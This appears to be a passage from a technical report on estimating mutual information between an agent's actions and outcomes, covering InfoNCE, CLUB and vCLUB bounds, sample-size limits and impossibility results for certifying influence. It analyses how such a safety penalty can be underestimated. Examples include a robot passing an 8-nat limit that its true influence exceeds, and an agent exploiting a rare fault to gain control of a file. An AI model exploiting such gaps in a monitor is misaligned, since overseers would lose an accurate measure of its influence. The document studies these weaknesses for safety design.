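$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a_j,s'_i)}}\right].$$

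Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that this is a lower bound on the MI without approximations. It is a clever application of NWJ. Start with one real pair $(a_1,s')$ and sample $K-1$ extra actions from the policy. The extra actions have nothing to do with $s'$, so the MI between the outcome and the whole set of $K$ actions is still $I(A;S')$. Now use NWJ with the critic

$$1+\ln\frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a_j,s')}.$$

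This gives

$$I(A;S') \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{m}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[\frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{m}\right].$$

In the last term, the outcome is unrelated to all $K$ actions, so the actions are interchangeable and each has the same expected ratio. The $K$ ratios always add up to $K$, because $m$ is the mean of the $K$ scores. Each ratio therefore has an expected value of 1, which cancels the 1 at the front. Averaging over which of the $K$ pairs is the real one gives the InfoNCE formula.

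The ceiling takes one more line. Moving the factor $1/K$ out of the denominator gives

$$\ln\frac{e^{f(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{f(a_j,s'_i)}} = \ln K + \ln\frac{e^{f(a_i,s'_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(a_j,s'_i)}} \le \ln K.$$

The denominator of the last fraction is a sum of positive terms that includes the numerator, so the fraction is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. InfoNCE therefore cannot exceed $\ln K$ for any critic or data. This limit is 6.24 nats with $K = 512$ and 8.32 nats with $K = 4{,}096$. Increasing the batch size eightfold raises the limit by only about two nats, but it increases the number of scores 64-fold because that number grows as $K^2$.

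InfoNCE also underestimates the MI when the MI is well below the ceiling. With $K = 2$, the ceiling for the noisy switch is 0.693 nats, far above its MI of 0.368 nats. But the two candidate actions are the same half the time, so the real one can't be identified, and the best possible critic gives only 0.184 nats. With $K = 64$, the best possible value rises to about 0.363 nats.

### Twenty pairs of Gaussians

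To see how much the ceiling matters, suppose a robot slides 20 crates across a floor. For each crate, the intended and final positions are Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, and the crates are independent of each other. A pair of Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ has an MI of $-\frac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so the total is

$$I = -\frac{20}{2}\ln(1-0.9^2) = -10\ln 0.19 = 16.6 \text{ nats}.$$

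Twenty pairs of correlated Gaussians are a standard test problem for MI estimators because the true MI is known. Here it is 16.6 nats, more than two and a half times the InfoNCE ceiling at $K = 512$ and about twice the ceiling at $K = 4{,}096$. Raising the ceiling to 16.6 nats would require about 16.3 million candidates and about 270 trillion scores for a single batch.

Each crate has an MI of just 0.83 nats, so a designer could estimate each crate's MI separately and add up the estimates. That works only because the designer knows which action goes with which outcome and that the crates don't affect one another. In a harder version of the test, Poole and colleagues mix the 20 outcomes with a random matrix and cube the results. This leaves the MI unchanged, but the designer no longer has 20 separate pairs to estimate.

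Some lower bounds have a higher ceiling or none at all. Poole and colleagues combine InfoNCE with NWJ, using a setting $\alpha$ that shifts weight from one to the other, and the ceiling rises to roughly $\ln(K/\alpha)$. With $K = 512$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ this is about 11 nats, still too low for the crates. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, go back to the tangent inequality and let a second function $u(a,s')$ choose a different tangent for every pair:

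$$I(A;S') \ge 1 - \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\Big[u(a,s') + e^{-u(a,s')}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(a')}\big[e^{f(a',s')-f(a,s')}\big]\Big].$$

This is a lower bound for any $f$ and $u$, and it equals the MI when both are optimal, regardless of the batch size. The optimal $u$ is $-\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$, so learning $u$ means learning the ratio that was missing at the start.

### The anchor correction

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE should not count as an estimator of MI. With the best critic, InfoNCE equals a $K$-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is below the MI for every finite $K$ unless the MI is zero.

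Researchers also can't recover the MI from the trained critic. The critic $f(a,s')$ enters the InfoNCE fraction as $r(a,s') = e^{f(a,s')}$. Multiplying $r$ by any positive factor $C(s')$ that depends only on the outcome scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the training objective doesn't change. The trained critic can therefore show which of several actions best fits an outcome, but not how much more likely than usual the outcome was given that action.

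Their correction, InfoNCE-anchor, adds another answer to the multiple-choice test: "none of these". In some of the questions, all $K$ candidate actions are unrelated to the outcome. The classifier gives the following probabilities, where $\nu$ is a positive number that the researcher sets:

$$P(\text{action } i) = \frac{r(a_i,s')}{\nu+\sum_j r(a_j,s')}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_j r(a_j,s')}.$$

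In a fraction $\nu/(K+\nu)$ of the questions, none of the candidate actions is right. The paper's defaults are $\nu = 1$ and $K$ equal to one less than the batch size, so with a batch of 512 the fraction is 1 in 512. The "none of these" answer fixes the scale of $r$, because doubling every $r$ now makes that answer less likely and gives wrong probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the best $r$ is exactly $\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$, and the estimate is the average of $\ln r$ over real pairs.

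This estimate has no $\ln K$ ceiling, and in Ryu and colleagues' tests it came closer to the true MI than the alternatives did. But it isn't a bound, so it can err in either direction, whereas the uncorrected estimate errs in a known one. If the trained $r$ is twice the true ratio everywhere, the corrected estimate is 0.693 nats too high, and if $r$ is half the true ratio everywhere, it is too low by the same amount.

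A correct scale also lets us score individual events. Ryu and colleagues used the learned ratio to predict which proteins interact, and for pairs of ligands and receptors the area under the ROC curve was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain InfoNCE cannot do this because of the unknown factor $C(s')$. The same factor would distort a penalty that penalizes an agent for each event separately, since the penalty would depend partly on an arbitrary number attached to each outcome.

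### Upper bounds and the environment's response

The main upper bounds start from the other conditional distribution, $p(s'\mid a)$, which describes how the environment responds to an action. They also need a guess $r(s')$ at how common each outcome is overall. (This $r$ is a probability distribution, not the ratio from the previous section.) Multiplying and dividing by $r(s')$ gives

$$I(A;S') = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\left[\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{r(s')}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(s')\,\|\,r(s')) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\left[\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{r(s')}\right].$$

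The variational marginal bound relies on a guess at the marginal distribution, and a wrong guess can only make the bound too high. In the noisy switch example, the lamp is on half the time. If someone guesses 70%, the bound is 0.455 nats instead of 0.368.

In high dimensions, a good guess at the overall distribution of outcomes is hard to find. The leave-one-out bound builds one from the batch. For outcome $s'_i$, it averages the known response over the other actions:

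$$I(A;S') \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(s'_i\mid a_i)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p(s'_i\mid a_j)}\right].$$

This is InfoNCE with $p(s'\mid a)$ as the critic's score, except that the denominator leaves out the real partner. Leaving out that term removes the ceiling and turns the lower bound into an upper bound. When $p(s'\mid a)$ is known, the MI lies between the two bounds, though they aren't always tight. For the noisy switch with $K = 2$, the lower bound is 0.184 and the upper bound is 0.879.

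Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, found the leave-one-out bound numerically unstable when they used it to minimize MI, and proposed a simpler one, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln p(s'\mid a)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}[\ln p(s'\mid a)].$$

It compares how well the known response explains real pairs with how well it explains shuffled ones. To see that it is an upper bound, subtract the MI, which is $\mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln p(s'\mid a)-\ln p(s')]$:

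$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} - I = \mathbb{E}_{p(s')}\Big[\ln p(s') - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}[\ln p(s'\mid a)]\Big].$$

Since $p(s')$ is the average of $p(s'\mid a)$ over actions, the bracketed term is zero or positive for every outcome by Jensen's inequality. CLUB equals the MI only when the action and outcome are independent.

CLUB avoids the logarithm of a sum, so an estimate that uses only one shuffled partner for each real pair is still right on average. However, the bound can be very loose. For two Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, it equals $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 4.26 nats at a correlation of 0.9, so the total for the 20 crates is 85.3 nats, compared with a true value of 16.6. The leave-one-out bound is never looser than CLUB on average, again by Jensen's inequality.

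### What happens when the response has to be learned

All three upper bounds require the true $p(s'\mid a)$. Researchers often know this distribution in the work the bounds come from. For instance, they may train a neural network to compress an image into a short code that carries little information about the original. They design the network, including its random noise, so they can calculate the probability of any code given any image.

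When the response is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a model $q(s'\mid a)$ on samples and put it in place of $p(s'\mid a)$. They call the result vCLUB:

$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln q(s'\mid a)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}[\ln q(s'\mid a)].$$

To find out how far this is from the MI, subtract the MI as before. The term $\ln p(s')$ involves only the outcome, so its average is the same over real pairs and shuffled ones, and we can group it with the shuffled term:

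$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}} - I = \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\left[\ln\frac{p(s')}{q(s'\mid a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\left[\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{q(s'\mid a)}\right].$$

Now multiply the top and bottom of each fraction by $p(a)$, and write $q(a,s')$ for $p(a)\,q(s'\mid a)$. Both terms become KL divergences:

$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}} = I + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a)p(s')\,\|\,q(a,s')\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a,s')\,\|\,q(a,s')\big).$$

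vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when the model is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the real joint distribution as to a distribution in which actions and outcomes are independent. A model that has learned too little about the agent's effects fails this condition. If $q$ ignores the action, the real and shuffled averages are equal, so vCLUB is zero however high the MI is.

vCLUB can fall below the MI even when the model is less inaccurate than this. For the noisy switch, which has a true failure rate of 10%, this happens once the model puts the rate above about 28%. If the model predicts that "on" usually turns the lamp off, vCLUB is $-0.879$ nats, and a penalty would reward the agent for using the switch. With the 20 crates, a model that predicts the average final position of every crate perfectly, but assumes a standard deviation of 1 around it, gives a vCLUB of 16.2 nats, slightly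 below the true MI of 16.6. If the model also predicts only half of each shift, vCLUB is 8.1 nats.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that vCLUB no longer guarantees an upper bound, but they prove a weaker result. If the average KL divergence of the true response from the model is at most $\varepsilon$, vCLUB is either an upper bound or within $\varepsilon$ of the MI. A designer who knew $\varepsilon$ could add it to vCLUB to get a valid upper bound. But $\varepsilon$ is the difference between how well the model predicts outcomes and how well the best possible model would, and calculating the latter requires knowing how random the environment is. To argue that $\varepsilon$ will be small, Cheng and colleagues consider outcomes that are Gaussian with a known spread, so the model only has to learn the mean.

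In tests on 20 pairs of Gaussians with an MI of up to 10 nats, vCLUB had the lowest reported bias of the methods compared. This is odd, because at 10 nats the exact CLUB would be 34.4, which is further from the true value than zero is. The low bias must therefore come partly from errors in $q$ that happened to offset the looseness of the bound, and there is no reason to expect this to happen elsewhere.

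The learned versions of the other two upper bounds lose their guarantees in the same way. For the variational marginal bound, a bad guess at $r(s')$ still raises the estimate, but a bad model of the response lowers it, so it stays an upper bound on the MI only if the first error is at least as large as the second.

Other researchers sometimes overlook the distinction between the true conditional distribution and the learned approximation $q$. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, to rely less on features such as length. They did this by minimizing the vCLUB estimate of mutual information between the feature and the reward model's internal representation of the answers. Their appendix claims that vCLUB is an upper bound "for any variational distribution",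 but the proof covers only the true conditional distribution and then substitutes the learned one. The claim fails if $q$ ignores the representation, because vCLUB is then zero even when the mutual information is positive. Their method may still work well in practice, and they update $q$ on every batch to keep it accurate, but a low estimate does not prove that the representation has lost its information about the feature.

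### What an agent's designer knows

An agent's designer knows its policy, having the program that runs it, so the lower bounds are easier to use here than in most other applications. The designer can use the policy to get $H(A)$ for the Barber–Agakov bound and to sample as many extra actions as InfoNCE needs. Nobody has to carry out these extra actions, because they serve as unrelated candidates, which only have to come from the right distribution.

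The policy does much less for the upper bounds. What they need is $p(s'\mid a)$, or $p(s'\mid s,a)$ with the state written out, and that belongs to the environment. Swapping the roles of the two variables doesn't help, because by Bayes' rule

$$p(a\mid s') = \frac{p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')},$$

which contains the same unknown response. A designer might know the response in a board game or a simple simulator. Most simulators can produce sample outcomes but can't give the probability of a particular one, and for customers, websites or a city's power supply there is no formula at all.

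An upper bound is easier to obtain in the privacy problem that Cundy and Ermon studied, in which actions must not reveal sensitive facts about the present. The policy itself is the distribution of the action given the state, so a designer can use the variational marginal bound to calculate a true upper bound on what the action reveals about the state. This is usually not possible for the other penalty, even though the two have almost the same form.

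The entropy of the actions, $H(A)$, is one valid upper bound, and computing it requires only the policy. But a penalty on $H(A)$ would not depend on the environment, and an agent that always pressed the button would receive no penalty.

The table compares the bounds on the 20 crates, assuming exact averages and the best possible critic or model.

| Estimate | Position relative to the MI | Requires the true $p(s'\mid a)$ | Value for the crates (true MI 16.6) |
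|---|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | Below | No | 16.6 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Below, but not with batch averages | No | 16.6 |
| NWJ | Below | No | 16.6 |
| InfoNCE, $K = 512$ | Below | No | At most 6.24 |
| InfoNCE-anchor | Either side | No | 16.6 |
| Variational marginal | Above | Yes | 16.6 |
| Leave-one-out | Above | Yes | Between 16.6 and 85.3 |
| CLUB | Above | Yes | 85.3 |
| vCLUB | Either side | No | 85.3 |

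### Why the direction matters

A lower bound $L$ on the mutual information $I$ can be written as $L = I - \text{gap}$. The critic is trained to raise $L$, and an agent that seeks empowerment also tries to raise it.

Under a safety penalty, the agent tries to lower $L$ while the critic is trained to raise it. A fall in $L$ can mean that the MI has fallen or that the gap has grown, and $L$ alone doesn't show which. If $L$ drops from 5 nats to 0.1, the true MI could be 0.1, 5 or 50. Poole and colleagues make the same point about trying to make the parts of a learned representation independent. They say this calls for an upper bound, although earlier work had minimized lower bounds.

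In the crate example, suppose a designer limits MI to 8 nats and checks it using InfoNCE with $K = 512$. The robot's MI is 16.6 nats, but the robot passes because the estimate can't exceed 6.24. If it gets better at controlling the crates and the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the MI rises to 39.2 nats and the robot still passes. If the designer instead used a penalty with $\lambda = 2$, the deduction would never exceed 12.5, whereas a deduction based on the true MI would be 33.2 at first and 78.3 after the improvement.

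Lower bounds are still useful for catching violations. If a valid lower bound is above the limit, the true MI is too, and the designer can reject the policy without knowing anything about the environment's response. But a lower bound below the limit doesn't justify approving the policy.

A valid upper bound, by contrast, can show that a policy is within the limit, but it may also lead the designer to reject policies that are. Suppose the limit is 20 nats and the designer knows the crates' response exactly. The robot's true MI of 16.6 nats is acceptable, but CLUB gives 85.3. To bring CLUB down to 20, the robot would have to reduce the correlation to 0.71, where its true MI is only 6.9 nats. It would give up far more control than the limit requires, which would reduce its performance without making it less safe.

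All of these inequalities hold for averages over the whole distribution, so a value calculated from one batch can fall on the wrong side of the MI by chance, even when the bound is valid and the critic is perfect.

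## How much mutual information a finite sample can prove or rule out

A value calculated from a finite sample can be wrong by chance, so a designer needs a certificate. This is a number computed from samples that, with high probability, lies below the true MI (a lower certificate) or above it (an upper certificate). A lower certificate can expose a violation, and an upper one can justify approving a policy.

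A certificate is distribution-free if its probability of being right holds for every distribution of actions and outcomes. Such a certificate would suit a safety penalty, since nobody knows exactly how a complicated environment responds. But distribution-free lower certificates can't be large, and upper ones are often no better than the highest value the MI could have.

### The ceiling on lower certificates

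Suppose an action is a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome records which of $n$ equal intervals the number falls in. The action determines the outcome, so the MI is $\ln n$. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) uses this example to show how quickly the number of samples needed grows with MI. An MI of $I$ nats means there are $e^I$ possible outcomes, and seeing them all takes at least that many samples. For 50 nats, that is about $5\times10^{21}$ samples.

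One can learn something about the number of outcomes without seeing them all, but only up to a point. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a ceiling that applies to every method. Let $B$ be any function of $N$ samples that is a 99% lower certificate for every distribution:

$$P\big(I(A;S') \ge B\big) \ge 0.99.$$

Then for $N \ge 50$, whatever the true distribution is,

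$$P\big(B \le 2\ln N + 5\big) \ge 0.96.$$

| Samples | Ceiling on the certificate (nats) |
|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 18.8 |
| $10^6$ | 32.6 |
| $10^9$ | 46.4 |
| $10^{12}$ | 60.3 |

A thousand times more data raises the ceiling on how much mutual information a sample can certify by only 13.8 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take at least $4\times10^{20}$ samples. This ceiling applies to every possible estimator, unlike the $\ln K$ ceiling of InfoNCE, which comes from that estimator's formula.

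The ceiling is less of an obstacle when the safety limit is strict. If the limit is 8 nats, a lower certificate only has to exceed 8 nats to show a violation, and the ceiling is 12.8 nats even with 50 samples. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a certificate this good exists.

### Mixing in a small share of another distribution

McAllester and Stratos first prove a simpler result about KL divergence. Suppose a statistician knows a distribution $p$ completely, has $N \ge 2$ samples from another distribution $q$, and computes a number $B$ that lies below $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever $p$ and $q$ are. Then $B$ is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$.

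The proof compares $q$ with a slightly altered distribution:

$$\tilde q(x) = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)q(x) + \frac1N\,p(x).$$

Since $\tilde q(x)$ is at least $p(x)/N$ everywhere, the ratio $p(x)/\tilde q(x)$ never exceeds $N$, so the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)$ is at most $\ln N$, however large the original divergence was.

The alteration is also hard to detect. We can make each of the $N$ draws from $\tilde q$ by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $1/N$, then drawing from $p$ on heads and from $q$ on tails. All $N$ tosses land tails with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is 1/4 for $N=2$ and rises towards $1/e \approx 0.368$ as $N$ grows. In that case, the sample has the same distribution as one drawn entirely from $q$.

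Now suppose $B$ exceeded $\ln N$ on more than $4\delta$ of the samples from $q$. It would then exceed $\ln N$ on more than $\frac14\times4\delta = \delta$ of the samples from $\tilde q$. This is a contradiction, because $B$ must also be valid for $\tilde q$, where the true divergence is at most $\ln N$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $N = 10^6$, $B$ is at most 13.8 nats with probability at least 0.96.

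MI is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the marginals, but applying the KL result to MI leaves a gap. The altered $\tilde q$ is usually not a product of two marginals, and a certificate for MI only has to work when the second distribution is such a product. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) takes this step. It states a version of the result in which the statistician has only samples from both distributions, and concludes that a lower bound on MI needs a number of samples exponential in the MI. McAllester and Stratos also find it awkward to assume that someone knows the joint distribution but has only samples from the marginals, so they prove their main theorem another way.

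### Counting repeats

For discrete variables, MI can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a lower certificate for MI is also a lower certificate for entropy. It is therefore enough to show that samples can't certify a large entropy. (Continuous variables add no difficulty, because dividing them into ever finer bins brings the MI of the bins as close as we like to the true MI.)

Take a variable with a huge number of possible values and choose a number $k$. Keep the probabilities of the $kN^2$ most likely values, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the next $kN^2$. The new variable has $2kN^2$ values, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. Every value outside the top $kN^2$ has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$. $N$ samples contain about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any of these rare values appears twice is at most about $1/(2k)$.

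This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people have an even chance of sharing a birthday because they form 253 pairs. The factor of 2 in $2\ln N$ arises for the same reason, since repeats can provide information about up to roughly $N^2$ values rather than $N$.

If no rare value repeats, the number of values that appear once, twice and so on has the same distribution for the original variable and the new one. A certificate based on these counts is therefore at most $\ln(2kN^2)$ with probability at least $1-\delta-1.01/k$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $k = 74$, this limit is just under $2\ln N + 5$ and holds with probability at least 0.976. With a thousand samples, the counts hardly distinguish 74 million equally likely values from infinitely many.

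That proof covers only certificates that depend on the counts. A certificate could also use the values themselves, which might show that some are missing from the new variable's list. The following argument, which is not in the paper, covers these certificates too. We can draw a list of $N^2$ action–outcome pairs from the true distribution and define a new distribution that picks uniformly from that list. Its MI is at most $\ln N^2 = 2\ln N$. With probability above 1/2, $N$ samples from it all come from different places in the list, and in that case they have the same distribution as $N$ samples from the true distribution. A 99% certificate can therefore exceed $2\ln N$ on at most 2% of datasets of $N$ samples from the true distribution.

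### An error in MINE's sample complexity

These results contradict a published claim about MINE, the neural estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, considered a critic with $d$ parameters whose scores lie between $-M$ and $M$. They stated that MINE comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value its critic can reach, with probability $1-\delta$, if

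$$n \ge \frac{2M^2\big(d\ln(16KL\sqrt d/\epsilon) + 2dM + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $K$ limits the size of the parameters and $L$ limits how fast the scores change as the parameters change. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) gives an example with 10,000 parameters, $M = 1$, $K = 0.1$ and $L = 1$. In this case, an accuracy of 0.1 nats with 95% confidence would take about 18.8 million samples.

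That is already a lot of data for a critic whose estimate can't exceed 2 nats, since both terms of the Donsker–Varadhan bound are at most $M$ in magnitude. For the 20 crates, with an MI of 16.6 nats, $M$ has to be at least 8.3, and the formula gives 3.3 billion samples. Even so, the formula greatly underestimates the number of samples needed.

McAllester and Stratos traced the error to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The limit depends on the range of the quantity being averaged, and Belghazi and colleagues used the range of the critic's score $f$ for $e^f$ as well. If $f$ runs from $-8.3$ to $8.3$, its range is 16.6, but $e^f$ runs from almost zero to about 4,024. The required number of samples is proportional to the square of the range, so this correction alone multiplies it by about 59,000. The corrected requirement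 grows exponentially with $M$. Rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of $e^f$, and a sample can easily miss them.

### Why there is no general upper certificate

To approve a policy, a designer needs a certified upper bound on the mutual information, and the limit on how large certified lower bounds can be does not address this. The following argument is original to this report, although published results come close to it.

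Start with actions and outcomes that are independent, so that the MI is zero. Now add a rare event with probability $\varepsilon$. When it happens, the agent takes an action $Z$ from a separate set that it never uses otherwise, and the outcome is an exact copy of $Z$. The action and the outcome each show whether the event happened, so

$$I(A;S') = h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\times 0 + \varepsilon H(Z) = h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon H(Z).$$

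The first term is the information about whether the event happened, and $\varepsilon H(Z)$ is the information in the copy. If $Z$ can take arbitrarily many values, the MI has no upper limit, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

If $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the chance that $N$ samples contain no instance of the event is at least 1/4, and about 37% for large $N$. Such a sample is exactly like one drawn from the independent variables.

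Suppose $U$ is a 99% upper certificate for every distribution. For any number $b$, giving $Z$ enough values raises the MI above $b$, so $U can be below $b$ on at most 1% of samples from the altered distribution. At least a quarter of those samples are exactly like samples from the independent variables, so $U$ can be below $b$ on at most 4% of samples from the independent variables. This is true for every $b$, so $U$ must be infinite on at least 96% of those samples, even though the true MI is zero. More data does not help, because the event can be made rare enough for any sample size.

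Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, use a similar construction. Their two variables are usually independent, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the second copies the first to within $e^{-a}$. The MI is then at least $a\varepsilon$, and $a$ can be as large as we like. They show that for any estimator, any sample size and any margin $C$, there is a distribution whose MI almost always exceeds the estimate by at least $C$. Foresti and colleagues test estimators on a version of the rare event, with the same formula for the MI.

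*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) explains why some evidence works in only one direction. A sample can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth may be too small to notice. MI behaves the same way. With a sample of size $N$, changing a share of $1/N$ of the distribution can raise MI from zero to any level. In the proof about KL divergence, a change of that size reduced a huge divergence to $\ln N$. Since $\ln N$ grows with the sample size, more data make it possible to certify larger lower bounds.

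An estimator can still converge to the true MI with unlimited data, and Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE does so with a suitable critic. But Pichler and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Paninski's *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003) reports a more general result by Antos and Kontoyiannis. For any estimator and any proposed convergence rate, there is a distribution for which the error shrinks more slowly, even when the variables are discrete and the entropy is finite.

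Paninski also found that standard confidence intervals drastically underestimate the error of the most common estimators when data are scarce. A narrow error bar around a low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the MI is low.

### When actions and outcomes are finite

An infinite certificate may seem to matter only in theory, since real actions and outcomes carry limited information. To hide 10 nats in an event that happens one time in a million, the copy would have to carry about 10 million nats, equivalent to a number with 4.3 million exact decimal digits.

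Suppose instead that an agent writes messages of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000. Normally the messages have no effect. But one time in a million a fault gives the agent direct access to a computer system, and whatever it writes becomes the new contents of a file. A message can carry at most $1{,}000\ln 50{,}000 = 10{,}820$ nats, so the MI is at most

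$$h(10^{-6}) + 10^{-6}\times 10{,}820 = 0.000015 + 0.010820 \approx 0.011 \text{ nats}.$$

An estimator that misses the fault entirely is wrong by only 0.011 nats, which would normally count as excellent accuracy. But during the fault, the agent has complete control of the file. If the agent writes a million messages a day, this will happen about once a day, and an optimizer may find ways to use it.

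With $\lambda = 2$, even a penalty based on the exact MI would deduct only 0.02 per message. The danger barely affects the average because MI weights the 10,820 nats of control by a probability of one in a million. The problem in this example is using MI to measure influence, since the estimate itself is accurate enough.

Even when there are only finitely many outcomes, a sample can hide much more MI than a rare event contributes. Suppose a fixed table determines whether the power stays on after each possible message, and its entries were set by coin tosses. The message determines the outcome, so the MI is almost exactly $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two outcomes. But unless a message repeats in the sample, the outcomes look like coin tosses independent of the messages. If the agent chooses uniformly among all ten-token messages, the chance of a repeat in a million samples is about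 $5\times10^{-36}$.

By the same reasoning, a distribution-free 99% upper certificate must be at least about 0.693 nats on 99% of samples, even if the messages have no effect. With $K$ possible outcomes instead of two, it must be about $\ln K$. The MI can never exceed $\ln K$, so the designer could have written down this certificate before collecting any data. In a closely related result, Pichler and colleagues show that for any estimator that converges to the true MI, and any sufficiently large sample size, there is a table for which the estimate is usually close to zero even though the first variable completely determines the second.

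In practice, encryption has a similar effect to filling in such tables by tossing coins. A server's encrypted copy of a message contains all the information in the message but looks random to anyone without the key.

When actions and outcomes are few enough for a sample to contain many repeats, the sample can give useful lower and upper bounds on MI. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that need no assumptions beyond the number of possible values. One of its examples has the same probabilities as the noisy switch, with a true MI of 0.368 nats. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gives a 95% interval from 0.265 to 0.475 nats, and a sharper one gives 0.358 to 0.382.

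The number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the product of the numbers of actions and outcomes. With 1,000 of each, their formula requires about 84 billion samples to get within 0.1 nats with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that the formula is loose, so a much smaller sample may be enough.

It takes less data simply to tell independence from an MI of at least $\epsilon$, without measuring how large the MI is. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, found how many samples this takes in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If the variable with more values has $d_1$ of them and the other has $d_2$, the number is

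$$\min\left\{\frac{d_1^{3/4}d_2^{1/4}}{\epsilon},\ \frac{d_1^{2/3}d_2^{1/3}}{\epsilon^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

For 1,000 actions, 1,000 outcomes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the test takes about 10,000 samples. For ten-token messages and a yes-or-no outcome, it takes about $6\times10^{32}$. With these sample sizes, the test is right only two-thirds of the time, but repeating it a few times makes it more reliable.

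### Assumptions that lift the limits

All these impossibility results depend on requiring a guarantee to hold for every distribution. A designer who can rule out some distributions may be able to prove much more, though that assumption may or may not be realistic.

A variable's entropy can be measured if we assume the variable has few possible values. *Memory Complexity of Estimating Entropy and Mutual Information* (2024) puts the number of samples needed for $n$ values on the scale of $n/\ln n$. That is about 4,600 samples for a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, but about 116 million for a pair of tokens. McAllester and Stratos note that this does not conflict with their theorem, because a variable with fewer possible values than the $N$ samples has an entropy below $\ln N$.

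For continuous variables, a bound can rely on smoothness instead of a short list of possible values. Exact copying produces a sharp ridge in the joint probability density, and assuming that the density changes gradually limits how sharp the ridge can be. Pichler and colleagues prove a confidence bound for densities with a known maximum slope on a known, bounded region, and show that the guarantee fails if either condition is dropped. Their method divides the region into cells and needs many more samples than cells. The 20 crates have 40 coordinates, counting intended and final positions, so dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^{40}$ cells.

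Foresti and colleagues obtain a more encouraging result for an estimator built on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. They assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the log-density changes. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to the dimension and more slowly than the MI. But this assumption also limits the MI. For a Gaussian pair with an MI of $I$ nats, the gradient changes at a rate of about $e^{2I}$, which is 5.3 for a crate with a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at a correlation of 0.99.

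Knowing the form of the distribution helps far more. Suppose the designer knows that the crates are independent of each other and that each pair of positions is Gaussian, and has to estimate only the correlations. Each estimated correlation has a standard error of $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt N$. The MI per crate changes by $\rho/(1-\rho^2)$ for each unit of correlation, so the standard error of the estimated MI per crate is $\rho/\sqrt N$. With a correlation of 0.99 and 10,000 samples, the designer can measure the total of 39.2 nats with a standard error of about 0.04 nats, even though the distribution-free ceiling for the same number of samples is 23.4 nats.

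However, the Gaussian model assumes that rare copying events don't occur, and the samples can't confirm this. Pichler and colleagues make the general point that such assumptions have to come from knowledge of the system, because data can't establish them.

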